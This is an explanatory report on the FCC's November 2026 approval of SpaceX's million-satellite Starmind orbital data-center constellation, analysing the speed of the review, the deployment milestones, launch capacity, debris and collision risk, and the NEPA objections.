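The FCC wanted to decide applications faster and with more automation. In the October 2025 proposal, which SpaceX quoted in its waiver requests, the agency compared its proposed process to an assembly line. Routine applications would move through standard steps at a predictable pace, leaving staff more time for unusual ones, and Starmind's was highly unusual.

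The FCC seems to have decided this case under Part 25, with the new policy influencing the result. SpaceX filed under Part 25, FCC staff cited that part's debris rules in their questions, and the license runs for 15 years, the usual Part 25 term. New FCC rules often take effect in stages, some months after the commissioners vote, so a case already under way can easily finish under the old rules.

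The new policy's influence is clearest in the decision to require no bond, since the FCC had argued in October 2025 that bonds do little good for systems that claim no priority. The bureau departed from both Part 25 and the October proposal by setting four milestones for SpaceX, the last of them 14 years away. Part 25 called for half the satellites within six years and all of them within nine, while the proposal would have required no milestones for a system like Starmind.

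The July order may have affected the terms, but it cannot have caused the quick start, because the bureau had accepted the application five months earlier. But the same leadership was responsible for both the order and the quick start, and it had been saying since at least October that it wanted to license satellites faster.

### Was ten months fast?

The FCC approved the application faster than those for other large systems, mostly because less time passed between filing and acceptance. The dates for the original second-generation Starlink network (Gen2) come from the FCC record for SpaceX's *Application for Fixed Satellite Service by Space Exploration Holdings, LLC* (2020). Those for the later Gen2 upgrade come from the FCC's January 2026 decision and the file numbers it lists.

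| System | Filed | Accepted | Decided | Days from filing to acceptance | Days from acceptance to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink Gen2 | 26 May 2020 | 23 December 2021 | 1 December 2022 | 576 | 343 |
| Starlink Gen2 upgrade | 11 October 2024 | 7 February 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 119 | 336 |
| Starmind | 30 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 November 2026 | 5 | 294 |

The Starmind review took 294 days after acceptance, about six weeks less than the review of the Gen2 upgrade and seven weeks less than that of the original Gen2. If the bureau had taken as long to accept the Starmind application as it did the upgrade, the whole case would have lasted well over a year.

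The FCC took 576 days to accept the original Gen2 application, but that figure overstates the delay because SpaceX substantially amended the application in August 2021. The FCC accepted it about four months after the amendment, and later took roughly as long to accept the upgrade. Four months therefore seems to have been normal for a large Starlink application, and five days was exceptional.

Other companies also waited longer than ten months. Logos Space Services, a start-up, applied in October 2024 and received its authorization about 15 months later, on 30 January 2026, the day SpaceX filed for Starmind. Amazon waited nearly 13 months, from July 2019 to July 2020, for authorization of its first constellation, which had 3,236 satellites.

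The FCC had waived its processing-round rules before it did so for Starmind. Ex Terra JSC's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* reports that the FCC waived them for Amazon on 10 February 2026, when it approved another 4,504 satellites, and had earlier waived them for SpaceX's Gen2 upgrade. It required both companies to join a later round for those systems, but SpaceX could keep Starmind out permanently because it accepted weaker rights for the system.

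Starmind's limited need for spectrum probably explains some of the speed. A company that wants to sell satellite internet service asks for large amounts of spectrum, and much of the argument in such cases is about how it will share that spectrum with other users. Starmind needs only a backup link with no protection from interference, so FCC staff had less to settle.

This shows in the length of the decisions. The 2022 Gen2 decision authorized 7,500 satellites and fills at least 46 pages of the FCC's official record, while the November order authorized up to a million in 14 pages. But questions that don't depend on spectrum, such as collisions and disposal, get harder as the number of satellites grows. The bureau kept to its schedule partly by postponing the hardest of these questions, those about the four upper shells.

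### Should the review have taken longer?

SpaceX argued that waiting would delay the benefits of Starmind without protecting anyone. It acknowledged that scientists do not yet understand how frequent launches and re-entries affect the atmosphere. It proposed to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure the effects, and make changes before expanding.

There are good arguments for approving the application quickly. SpaceX was still designing the satellites, so a two-year study might have examined hardware it would never launch. Some of the open questions, such as how often the lasers will fail, can be answered only by flying many satellites. And Amazon and Viasat would have benefited from a delay even if all their objections had been wrong, so the FCC had good reason not to slow down because of the volume of opposition.

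The opposing case is mainly about the order of events. In its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to refuse or postpone the waivers until SpaceX had supplied more detail, but not to reject the system. SpaceX supplied much of that detail in its May letter, 84 days after petitions were due. Outside experts might have found problems in the letter, as the wrong tilt suggests, but the February schedule set no date for them to respond to it.

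The disagreement is also about how much the FCC committed itself to by approving a million satellites at once. If the agency is willing to refuse the upper shells, the large number does little harm, because SpaceX still has to make its case before using them. But a company that has built factories and rockets because of an approved total will be harder to refuse than one whose request is still pending.

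The FCC was more careful with Starlink Gen2. It authorized 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 satellites SpaceX wanted, left the rest undecided, and took another three years to approve 7,500 more. It could have done something similar with Starmind by licensing only the satellites in orbits below 600 km. SpaceX could have started just as early, and by its own figures those orbits have room for nearly 200,000 satellites.

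The quick decision on the lower shells is easier to defend than the million-satellite total. Even so, the FCC had time for proper comment on the new information. The grant came 180 days after SpaceX's May letter, so the FCC could have repeated the whole 47-day exchange and still issued its decision on 25 November.

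## By when must the satellites be operating, and what happens if they are not?

SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite operating by 25 November 2033 and all of them by 25 November 2040. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* lists two deadlines in between, for the first 10 percent and the first half.

| Deadline | Satellites operating | Net additions per day since the previous deadline | Starship flights per day |
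|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 | 3 to 5 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 | 7 to 12 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 | 14 to 23 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume SpaceX only just meets each deadline, no satellite needs replacing, and each Starship carries 30 to 50 satellites, as in the estimates Jin mentions.

The 2040 date is a condition of the license, not a forecast. The FCC would give the same 14 years to a system of 50 satellites. SpaceX gave no date in its March response, even for the first satellite.

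To meet a deadline under the FCC's older rule, *47 C.F.R. § 25.164*, an operator must launch its satellites, place them in their assigned orbits and operate them as the license prescribes. The FCC set the same duties for the second generation of Starlink, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*, and nothing suggests that it requires less of Starmind.

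This would make a noticeable difference at the rates in the table. SpaceX says it typically spends one to three days checking a new Starlink satellite and another 15 to 17 days raising it to its working altitude. If Starmind satellites took as long, 11,000 to 14,000 would be in transit at any moment during the last two years, and none would count yet.

### Where the dates come from

Part 25 of the FCC's rules gives operators six years to have half their satellites operating and nine years for the rest. Those deadlines would have required 500,000 Starmind satellites by November 2032 and a million by November 2035. SpaceX asked the FCC to set no milestones, arguing that rigid ones "would stifle iteration".

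The FCC set milestones for SpaceX, but the early ones are very lenient. SpaceX needs one satellite operating a year after the old rule would have required half a million, and 100,000 by the date when the old rule would have required a million.

The timetable matches the one in Part 100, the new rules the commissioners adopted in July. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*, a law firm's guide to those rules, lists the deadlines for systems that stay out of processing rounds: one satellite within seven years of the license, 10 percent within nine, half within 12 and all within 14. The FCC took these deadlines from the ITU, so Starmind follows the ITU's schedule through an FCC rule.

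The FCC counts its deadlines from the day it grants the license, while the ITU counts from the day it receives a country's filing for the system. The ITU's deadlines for the same satellites can therefore fall earlier.

In other respects the license looks like a Part 25 license. It lasts 15 years, whereas the default term is 20 years under the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that created Part 100. The Space Bureau apparently put the new milestones in a license it granted under the old rules. Requiring the old milestones would have made little difference, because the July order generally lets operators licensed outside a processing round switch to the new ones.

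The commissioners expect companies to meet strict deadlines in exchange for priority. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* explains that a company that joins a processing round must still meet the six- and nine-year deadlines. The FCC sees less reason to hurry a company that has no priority and delays nobody else.

SpaceX gets no extra time for the four closed shells. Under Part 100, the deadlines for a conditional grant run from the day the FCC issues it, even if the operator takes years to satisfy the conditions. According to Greenberg Traurig, the FCC wanted to keep companies from using conditional grants to extend their deadlines. The dates in the November order have the same effect. If the FCC approved SpaceX's debris plan for the higher orbits only in 2033, the company would still need to have 100,000 satellites operating two years later.

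The FCC was equally firm about dates with Starlink. When it allowed SpaceX to double the second-generation network to 15,000 satellites in January 2026, it kept counting the deadlines from the original license. SpaceX must have half of the satellites operating by 1 December 2028, six years after that license, and the rest by December 2031.

### What would a missed deadline cost?

It would probably cost SpaceX less than it would cost most operators, because SpaceX has neither a bond nor any spectrum priority to lose.

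Under Part 25, an operator must post a surety bond within 30 days of receiving its license and forfeits the money if it misses the six-year milestone. SpaceX asked for a waiver, but Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, attributes the lack of a bond to the new rules, which require one only from companies that choose to join a processing round. By this account, the requirement did not apply to SpaceX, so the FCC did not waive it.

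A bond would have made little difference. Companies in a processing round now post $10 million, which is $10 per satellite for a system of a million. The amount falls as they deploy their satellites and reaches zero once 90 percent are in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Holland & Knight (2026), also a law firm, lists lower spectrum priority among the penalties for missing a milestone. The FCC has already imposed a similar penalty on Amazon, which was supposed to have half of its first 3,236 satellites working by July 2026 and asked for more time. According to Canales, an FCC order in June gave Amazon a month of weaker spectrum rights for every month of delay. That hurts a company that sells internet service, but it would not hurt SpaceX with Starmind, which already ranks below the other satellite operators on its frequencies.

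The FCC could instead limit the number of satellites. Under Part 25, an operator that misses the six-year milestone generally has its license permanently capped at the number it has deployed. The commissioners dropped this cap for systems in processing rounds because it left companies with networks they could never finish. Greenberg Traurig's guide describes no penalty for systems outside a round.

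The ITU's remedy is milder, and the FCC might copy it along with the dates. If an operator has deployed less than 10 percent of its satellites at the nine-year mark, the ITU cuts the number on its register to ten times the number in orbit. The limit is twice the number in orbit at the 12-year mark, and only the number in orbit at the 14-year mark. If SpaceX had 40,000 satellites working in November 2035, the old FCC cap would hold it at 40,000 permanently, but the ITU's formula would let it grow to 400,000.

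It is unclear which formula the FCC would choose, and it could also grant an extension. The first deadline is by far the easiest to meet, but missing it would be the most serious failure, because either formula would leave SpaceX with nothing if it had no satellites in orbit.

SpaceX could also ask for a license for fewer satellites before a deadline. If it cut its authorized total to 300,000, it would presumably need 30,000 satellites in 2035 instead of 100,000. Because it has no bond at stake, it would lose nothing by giving up satellites it no longer planned to build.

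### Launching enough satellites

Even if mass production does not start until late 2027, SpaceX will have about six years to get one satellite working, so any serious attempt at a demonstration should meet the 2033 deadline.

The later deadlines are much harder to meet. SatNews (2026) reported in January that SpaceX had recently launched its 11,000th Starlink satellite, an average of between four and five a day since large-scale launches began in May 2019. SpaceX would need to launch Starmind satellites at about 30 times that rate between 2033 and 2035 if it delayed launches as long as the deadlines allowed.

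SpaceX would do better to start early. If it launched at a steady pace from late 2028, it would need about 290 to 480 Starship flights a year to have 100,000 satellites by November 2035, or 1,700 to 2,800 a year to have a million by November 2040.

According to Canales, SpaceX is allowed up to about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. He reports that Starship had reached orbit twice as of 1 December 2026. If SpaceX used all 145 launches every year from now on and carried only Starmind satellites, it would have 39,000 to 65,000 of them in orbit by the 2035 deadline.

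SpaceX therefore cannot meet the 2035 milestone under present approvals. Two or three times as many flights as are now approved would be enough, though, and SpaceX has nine years to get permission for them and learn to fly that often. The 2040 milestone would take 11 to 19 times the approved number, which is hard to imagine without a very different launch industry.

Replacing worn-out satellites would increase the number needed in later years. SpaceX designs Starlink satellites to last about five years. If Starmind satellites last as long, those launched between 2033 and 2035 will wear out between 2038 and 2040, when SpaceX also needs 684 satellites a day to expand the system. SpaceX would then need 821 new satellites a day during those two years. After that, keeping a million satellites in service would take 200,000 new ones a year, or nearly 550 a day.

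SpaceX's own goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year is even more ambitious than the license. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, SpaceX would need about 830,000 satellites a year and would use up its authorization in 14 months. More powerful satellites would reduce that number, but they would probably also be heavier, so the number of launches might not fall as much.

### Is Starmind a real plan?

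Amazon didn't think so. It called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said that deploying it would take centuries.

The claim about centuries is reasonable if Starship's launch rate stays the same. At 145 flights a year, launching a million satellites would take 140 to 230 years. But nobody expects the rate to stay the same for a century. The calculation shows how much SpaceX would have to increase its launch capacity, but it is little evidence of whether SpaceX can do so.

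SpaceX also may not want to build so many satellites. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, and all of them found that computing costs more in orbit than on the ground, with estimates ranging from about 50 percent more to over three times as much. If that gap lasts, SpaceX could stop at a small fleet even if it has every launch it needs.

SpaceX answered Amazon mostly by comparing their records. It wrote that it was operating over 10,000 Starlink satellites, while Amazon had launched 180 of the 3,236 in its first license and was asking for more time. SpaceX was relying on Starship to launch Starmind, and said the rocket could carry "millions of tons of mass per year" once it was flying at full rate. That would be enough for a system weighing three million tons, but SpaceX did not say when it expected Starship to reach that rate.

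SpaceX's record is good evidence that it can build, launch and run satellites by the thousand, which no one else has done, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with a fleet 100 times as large that depends on a rocket that has reached orbit twice.

The Space Bureau denied Amazon's petition without settling the argument, leaving commercial viability to SpaceX. The FCC has long avoided judging business plans. Bonds and early milestones made that easier, because a company that could lose money and had half its satellites due in six years had good reason not to apply for a system it couldn't build. SpaceX has no money at stake in this license and must have only one satellite operating within seven years, so very little will test its plan before 2033.

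TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned the FCC in January, while the new rules were still a proposal, that relaxed milestones would invite speculative applications and "spectrum warehousing", or holding frequencies without using them. Starmind is a poor example of spectrum warehousing because SpaceX can't keep others off its frequencies, but the concern is harder to dismiss for orbits.

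### Can an unused license reserve an orbit?

SpaceX accused Amazon of contradicting itself by arguing both that Starmind was unlikely to fly and that it would shut out competitors. Both claims can be true, because even an unbuilt system can hinder other companies if they have to plan around it.

SpaceX has not legally reserved anything, and it told the FCC that it had never claimed exclusive access to any shell or priority over future systems. Blue Origin wanted the license to include a statement that SpaceX called a truism. SpaceX objected mainly to being the only company singled out.

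The license may still burden other companies. Under its debris rules, the FCC asks applicants about collision risks from planned satellites as well as those already in orbit. A company that wants to use one of Starmind's shells may now have to explain how it would avoid satellites that SpaceX might never launch, and its investors will probably want the same explanation.

SpaceX argued that Starmind would leave room for several systems of the same size. It calculated that Starmind would occupy 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. The arithmetic is right, and SpaceX got the figure by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each of the 1,544 orbital planes in its March layout and adding up the volume of the tubes.

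But volume is a poor measure of how much room is left for other operators. In the March layout, half the satellites share 44 sun-synchronous rings, with more than 11,000 satellites in each. They would travel about four kilometers apart, so one would pass any given point on the ring roughly every half second. Hardly any operator would want to send its own satellites through such a ring, even though most of it would be empty space.

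Dawn-dusk rings are also scarcer than the total volume suggests. Each altitude has only two, one where satellites cross the equator heading north at about 6 a.m. and one where they do so at about 6 p.m. Another company could use the many altitudes above or below SpaceX's rings. But dawn-dusk orbits suit orbital data centers best, and SpaceX's layout would fill one of the two rings at each of 44 altitudes.

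Amazon's concern is therefore justified if SpaceX builds all or much of the system, because an operator with thousands of satellites in a ring can effectively exclude others without a legal right to do so. If SpaceX builds little, the license does much less harm, because a competitor can apply for the same orbits and the FCC has no reason to keep them empty. The worst case for competitors is probably several years of uncertainty, in which SpaceX has launched only a few satellites but might launch many more. The milestones allow this to continue until 2035.

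SpaceX's experience with Starlink helps explain why it asked for so many satellites. It plans 42,000 Starlinks and had launched about 11,000, roughly a quarter, by January 2026. Part of the gap exists because the FCC has deferred 14,988 of the satellites SpaceX requested for the second generation. But SpaceX also had good reasons to ask for more than it could launch soon. The original second-generation application took two and a half years, and a company that waits until it needs permission may end up with finished satellites it can't launch. Permission for a large number also leaves room to change the design, or to expand if demand is strong.

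The old rules discouraged companies from requesting far more satellites than they could deploy, because an operator that did so was likely to miss the halfway milestone, lose its bond and have its license capped. Outside a processing round, operators no longer post a bond, and the halfway milestone is 12 years away. A company that expects to build 50,000 data-processing satellites now has little reason not to ask for a million.

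## What must SpaceX do about collisions and retired satellites?

A collision at orbital speed can turn two satellites into thousands of fragments, each able to destroy another satellite. The FCC's requirements for SpaceX to prevent this depend mostly on altitude. The agency has accepted a debris plan for satellites below 600 km and requires a final plan before any fly higher.

### Why altitude matters

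Even at 600 km there is a trace of air, which gradually slows a satellite moving at more than 7 km a second. The satellite sinks into denser air, which slows it further until it burns up. But the air thins quickly with height. Its average density at 700 km is about a quarter of that at 600 km, and at 1,000 km it is about a fiftieth.

NASA's rule of thumb is that debris left below 600 km falls back to Earth within several years. At 800 km this often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km it takes a thousand years or more.

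A dead Starmind satellite would fall faster than an ordinary one because it would present more area to the air for its mass, so drag would slow it more. An ordinary satellite presents about 0.01 square meters per kilogram. According to SpaceX's May letter, AI1 has an area of 800 square meters and a mass of 3,000 kg. If it tumbled, it would present half that area on average, or about 0.13 square meters per kilogram, so it should come down about 13 times as fast.

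| Starting altitude | Ordinary dead satellite | Dead AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| 575 km | 8 years | 7 months |
| 715 km | 60 years | 5 years |
| 975 km | 1,000 years | 75 years |

These are rough estimates for average solar activity. When the Sun is quiet, the upper atmosphere contracts, and a satellite can take several times as long to fall. A dead satellite that stayed edge-on to the airflow would also take longer to fall.

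The 600 km limit appears cautious for AI1, which by these estimates might fall from 715 km in about five years unaided. But SpaceX is still changing the design, and a later model could be heavier for its size. The exact limit also matters little, since SpaceX has no shell between 600 and 686 km.

A satellite's lightness would not help much after a collision. Thin pieces of solar array would fall quickly, but dense pieces, such as bolts and pump parts, would behave more like ordinary debris and could stay in orbit for a thousand years if they came from the highest shells.

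### The five-year rule and SpaceX's request

The FCC adopted the five-year rule for re-entry in 2022, replacing a 25-year limit. The five years start when the mission ends, so a satellite can operate for a decade and still comply.

To comply, SpaceX would have to use the thrusters to lower each satellite in the upper shells while it still had fuel and working controls, because drag alone would take too long to bring it down from that height.

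SpaceX asked for the option of moving retired satellites to a disposal orbit around the Earth or an orbit around the Sun. Either would reduce the pollution from re-entries, but neither is clearly easier than bringing the satellites down.

A three-ton satellite at 975 km with thrusters as efficient as Starlink's would need about 45 kg of propellant to descend to 300 km, where drag would bring it down within days. Climbing above 2,000 km would take about 55 kg, and the satellite would stay there for thousands of years. Leaving Earth for an orbit around the Sun would take roughly 750 kg, a quarter of the satellite's mass.

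The solar option therefore looks impractical for large numbers of satellites unless SpaceX changes the design. Disposal orbits are feasible, but retired satellites would accumulate there permanently, and nobody could steer them. GeekRadar similarly says that naming a destination in the request does not show that retired hardware can reach it.

The five-year rule applies to every Starmind satellite for as long as the Space Bureau leaves the request undecided.

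The rules may also change before SpaceX files its final plan. In the July order that created Part 100, the FCC (2026) made further proposals on debris and on sharing ephemeris data, which are operators' predictions of where their satellites will be.

### What SpaceX has to report

Every January and July, SpaceX must report how many satellites are in orbit and how many have re-entered. According to GeekRadar, it must also report how often it took action because another object was due to pass dangerously close to a satellite.

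SpaceX already files such reports for Starlink. In a letter accompanying the July 2026 reports, SpaceX (2026) says that these reports stem from voluntary commitments that the FCC wrote into its 2021 and 2022 orders.

SpaceX reported 148,696 Starlink collision-avoidance maneuvers in the six months to 30 November 2025, according to Space Intel Report. That is about 810 a day for a fleet of eight or nine thousand satellites, or roughly three per satellite each month. At that rate, a million satellites would make about one maneuver every second.

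The real number could be higher or lower. SpaceX moves its satellites when the odds of a collision are much smaller than most operators would act on, so the Starlink count partly reflects caution. SpaceX can also arrange its own satellites so that they are rarely at risk of hitting one another. But AI1 is a much larger target than a Starlink satellite, and every maneuver changes where other operators should expect to find it.

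That makes shared data essential. The same Space Intel Report headline mentions continued problems with "operators' slipshod reporting". If an operator publishes poor predictions or moves a satellite without warning, even a very good avoidance system on the other satellite can fail.

The number of dead satellites still in orbit would be the most useful figure for judging the debris risk, but GeekRadar does not list it among the required contents of the Starmind reports. The number of satellites re-entering the atmosphere is a poor substitute because it combines those that SpaceX brought down on purpose with those that failed and fell.

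### What would make the FCC step in?

SpaceX's filing for the upper shells is the clearest trigger for FCC review, because the agency will have to decide whether the final debris plan is good enough.

It is less clear what would make the FCC act on the lower shells. Neither GeekRadar nor EconoTimes mentions a number of failures or collisions at which SpaceX would have to stop launching. The FCC can still investigate a licensee or seek to change its license, but it would have to decide for itself that the reports justified doing so.

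The 2022 license for Starlink Gen2 was more specific. The FCC (2022) adopted a measure called object-years, which adds up the time that all failed satellites will remain in orbit. If the total passed 100, SpaceX had to stop deploying satellites until it convinced the agency that it had dealt with the problem.

Object-years are a good measure because they account for altitude. About 170 dead AI1 satellites at 575 km would add up to 100 object-years, while just two at 975 km would exceed that total.

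A similar limit would suit Starmind, although 100 may be too low for a fleet that could be more than 100 times as large. SpaceX has good commercial reasons to keep its failure rate down, since debris would threaten its own satellites first. But without a limit, the company would itself decide whether a worrying failure rate justified stopping a very expensive launch campaign.

NASA has to keep launch opportunities open and protect the International Space Station, which flies at a little over 400 km. Starmind's satellites would operate well above the station but pass through its altitude on the way up and again on the way down. If every satellite in a full fleet worked for five years and then re-entered, about 550 would descend past the station each day.

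Under a 2021 agreement with NASA, SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites when they come too close to a NASA spacecraft, so that the two sides do not both move and steer into each other. The agreement was written for Starlink, and press accounts of the November order do not describe an equivalent duty for Starmind, though the order may contain one.

### The objections about collisions

Amazon and Viasat objected over debris and collision risks. Both compete with SpaceX, but they also operate satellites that a collision could damage.

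Secure World Foundation's view is harder to dismiss as self-interested. Smith, in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, quotes it describing the orbital data center applications as "a qualitative shift in the scale" of satellite operations. The foundation wanted a "robust technical review". Smith adds that collisions are a real concern with so many satellites in dawn-dusk orbits, which rival data center companies also want.

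The Center for Space Environmentalism's complaint about cumulative risks is the most important objection because the FCC mostly assesses satellites one at a time.

The FCC limits each satellite's chance of hitting a large object to 1 in 1,000. That is strict for a system of 50 satellites, but a million satellites that only just met the limit could have 1,000 collisions.

The FCC has considered regulating the total probability of collisions. In a decision reconsidering its debris rules, the FCC (2024) lists "the total probability of collisions with large objects" among the subjects it raised in 2020, along with bonds that operators would forfeit if they failed to dispose of their satellites.

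SpaceX's collision risk estimates for the lower shells may be far below the limit. But the rules let an operator count the risk as zero while a satellite can steer around large objects, so the estimate for the fleet depends heavily on how many satellites lose the ability to steer.

In March, SpaceX answered its opponents with its Starlink record and its calculation of how little of the available volume Starmind would occupy. The record is the better argument because the calculation applies only to satellites that stay on their assigned paths, and a dead satellite drifts off its path and crosses many others.

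### What a small failure rate would leave in orbit

The table shows how many dead satellites would be in orbit after SpaceX had kept its shells full for 15 years, based on the decay times above. The two cases are if 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the satellites fail in their working orbits and can no longer be steered. In both, SpaceX replaces every satellite after five years.

| Altitude | Satellites in service | Dead in orbit if 1% fail | Dead in orbit if 0.1% fail |
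|---|---|---|---|
| About 575 km | 200,000 | 230 | 23 |
| About 715 km | 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| About 975 km | 500,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The rows show each pair of shells near its maximum, so they add up to more than the million satellites SpaceX may operate.

At 575 km, drag removes dead satellites almost as fast as new ones fail. SpaceX would replace 40,000 satellites a year there. At a 1 percent failure rate, 400 of those would fail, but each would fall out of orbit after about seven months. At 975 km, hardly any would have fallen by the end of the 15 years, so the number of dead satellites would keep growing.

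A 1 percent failure rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) requires each satellite to have at least a 90 percent chance of successful disposal, with a goal of 99 percent or better for large systems. SpaceX could meet that goal exactly and still leave 15,000 dead satellites in the highest shells.

Dead satellites can't avoid one another. If they moved at random within their shells, 23 of them near 575 km would collide about once a century. The 1,500 near 975 km would collide about 19 times a year, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites.

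This crude estimate counts a clipped solar array as a collision. Counting only impacts between the satellites' bodies would cut the rate by about a factor of ten, but would still leave around two collisions a year, each producing long-lived fragments.

Working satellites would also have to avoid the dead ones. Without avoidance, the 500,000 working satellites near 975 km would hit the 1,500 dead ones about 12,000 times a year. If SpaceX prevented 99.9 percent of those collisions, about 12 a year would remain. It would need to do far better, which is possible when ground radar tracks the dead satellites well but gets harder as fragments accumulate.

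SpaceX can reduce the problem by finding faulty satellites early. It checks new Starlink satellites in a low orbit before raising them, so any that arrive broken soon fall out of orbit. If it does the same with Starmind, the failure rates in the example would apply only to satellites that passed those checks and failed later.

The example supports the bureau's decision to treat the lower and upper shells differently. In the lower shells, a failure rate of 0.1 percent looks manageable, and SpaceX would have time to correct a higher rate while the fleet was small. In the highest shells, even 0.1 percent looks too high for a fleet of this size. A convincing final plan would need to show a much lower rate, a smaller fleet, or a way to remove satellites that have stopped responding.

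### Satellites just above the open shells

Boucher found that the order has implications for Canadian satellites both in orbit and awaiting launch. Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites, which the government uses to monitor ships, sea ice and land by radar, fly in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 593 km. SpaceX's planned sun-synchronous group in the lower shells would reach 585 km.

A gap of 8 km is enough as long as all satellites stay in their intended orbits. Dead Starmind satellites from the lower group would sink away from the Canadian satellites, so the main danger from that group is a collision, which would scatter fragments both upward and downward.

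If SpaceX opens the upper shells, its satellites will also have to cross RADARSAT's altitude on the way up and back down. Electric thrusters raise and lower a satellite gradually, so each crossing would take many orbits. Dead satellites from the upper shells would cross too, without anyone steering them.

Telesat, a Canadian satellite company, faces a similar situation at a higher altitude. It plans to place some of its Lightspeed internet satellites at about 1,015 km, just above Starmind's maximum altitude of 1,002 km. SpaceX's next debris plan matters more to Telesat than the one the FCC has accepted, and Telesat will presumably have another chance to comment during the license modification.

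### The Starlink precedent

The FCC had already divided a SpaceX constellation this way when it approved the first 7,500 Gen2 satellites, limiting their number and altitudes "to address concerns about orbital debris and space safety".

When the agency doubled that number in January 2026 and deferred the remaining 14,988, it considered the Gen2 satellites still largely unproven in orbit and had concerns about operating them at higher altitudes, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. Any expansion would depend on further review and on data about the satellites' performance.

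The FCC deferred every satellite beyond the 15,000 it authorized. These included the 468 satellites that SpaceX's Gen2 plan placed above 600 km, at 604 and 614 km, and many thousands meant for lower orbits. SatNews incorrectly describes the deferred satellites as those meant for orbits above 600 km.

The FCC held back Gen2 satellites even at altitudes it considered acceptable because it wanted to see how the first ones performed. SpaceX can keep adding Starmind satellites below 600 km without first showing the FCC that the early ones work well.

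The argument for caution about unproven satellites applies at least as strongly to Starmind. AI1 is larger than a Starlink satellite and has a liquid cooling system that SpaceX has not operated at this scale in orbit. The FCC could have set an initial limit in the lower shells, such as 10,000 satellites, until SpaceX had reported a year of results. This would have burdened the company little, since launching that many will take some time.

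SpaceX's decisions about Starlink also show the safety advantages of lower orbits. In 2020 it asked to move 2,824 planned satellites from 1,100–1,300 km to 540–570 km. The FCC (2020) considered the request and later granted it. In January 2026 SpaceX announced plans to lower about 4,400 more satellites from around 550 km to 480 km, partly so that any that failed would fall out of orbit within months instead of years.

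SpaceX wants to put Starmind satellites in higher orbits, mainly for sunlight. A low dawn-dusk orbit still passes through the Earth's shadow for part of the year, while a higher one largely avoids it. SpaceX will have to persuade the FCC that the extra hours of power justify putting satellites where a failed one could remain for decades.

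## Why did the FCC set aside the environmental and astronomical objections?

The Space Bureau ruled that these objections were outside the FCC's authority. It did not find that Starmind would be harmless to telescopes or the atmosphere. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* describes the ruling as covering any impact on the environment or astronomy. Semblen's *FCC Approves SpaceX 1 Million-Satellite Constellation*, a digest of press coverage, cites CNBC's report that the agency dismissed concerns outside its authority, including environmental ones. According to Canales, the bureau also declined any environmental review.

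The ruling involves both environmental and communications law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, but it doesn't stop them from approving a harmful project after the study. Communications law determines whether the FCC may count such harm against an applicant when it decides if a license serves the public interest.

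The Supreme Court held in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) that an agency need not study an effect it has no power to prevent. If the FCC cannot act on light pollution, it therefore has a good argument for not studying it. Even if the FCC is free to consider effects on telescopes, it would not necessarily have to study them.

### Forty years of skipping the detailed study

NEPA lets an agency identify types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect and skip the detailed study for them. The FCC has relied on one of these "categorical exclusions" for satellite licenses since 1986. An objector can overcome it by showing that a particular license may have a significant effect and that the circumstances are extraordinary.

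The FCC wrote that rule before anyone was planning constellations of thousands of satellites. In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the FCC to reexamine whether the exclusion suited large constellations, because the FCC had not documented why it should apply to them.

By then, the exclusion had already been challenged in court. Viasat (2021) appealed the FCC's decision to let SpaceX move more than 2,800 Starlink satellites to lower orbits, arguing that the agency should have studied the environmental effects first. In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the environmental challenge without deciding whether Viasat was right. Viasat had to show that it faced an injury of its own, and the court found the risk of a collision too speculative. Viasat also couldn't base its challenge on the business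 it stood to lose to SpaceX, because NEPA isn't meant to protect companies from competition.

*International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC* (2024) got further. The association, now called DarkSky International, challenged the 2022 license for the first 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, and this time the court did review the FCC's reasoning. It upheld the agency's decision to rely on the exclusion, for reasons specific to each kind of harm:

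- On reflected sunlight, it accepted that SpaceX's work with astronomers to dim its satellites was enough to avoid a significant effect.
- On metal from re-entries, it upheld a finding that rested partly on two studies begun by the European Space Agency, which had concluded that the effect was negligible next to other human activities.
- On rocket launches, it let the FCC leave the review to the FAA.

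SpaceX overstated these cases in March when it told the FCC the court had affirmed that NEPA does not apply to satellites. The court had approved using a categorical exclusion, which is a way of complying with NEPA. In its own footnotes, SpaceX quoted an earlier ruling from the same court that such exclusions "are not exemptions or waivers of NEPA review".

The FCC had been devoting less space to environmental arguments in its Starlink decisions. Judging by the passages SpaceX cites, it gave them 21 paragraphs in 2021, 13 in its *Order and Authorization* (2022) and two in January 2026.

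### The September 2026 exemption

On 30 September 2026, eight weeks before the Starmind grant, the commissioners voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) places the vote in a wider campaign of deregulation. The exemption makes an objector's position much worse, because strong evidence of harm could in principle overcome the old exclusion but is irrelevant if NEPA does not apply.

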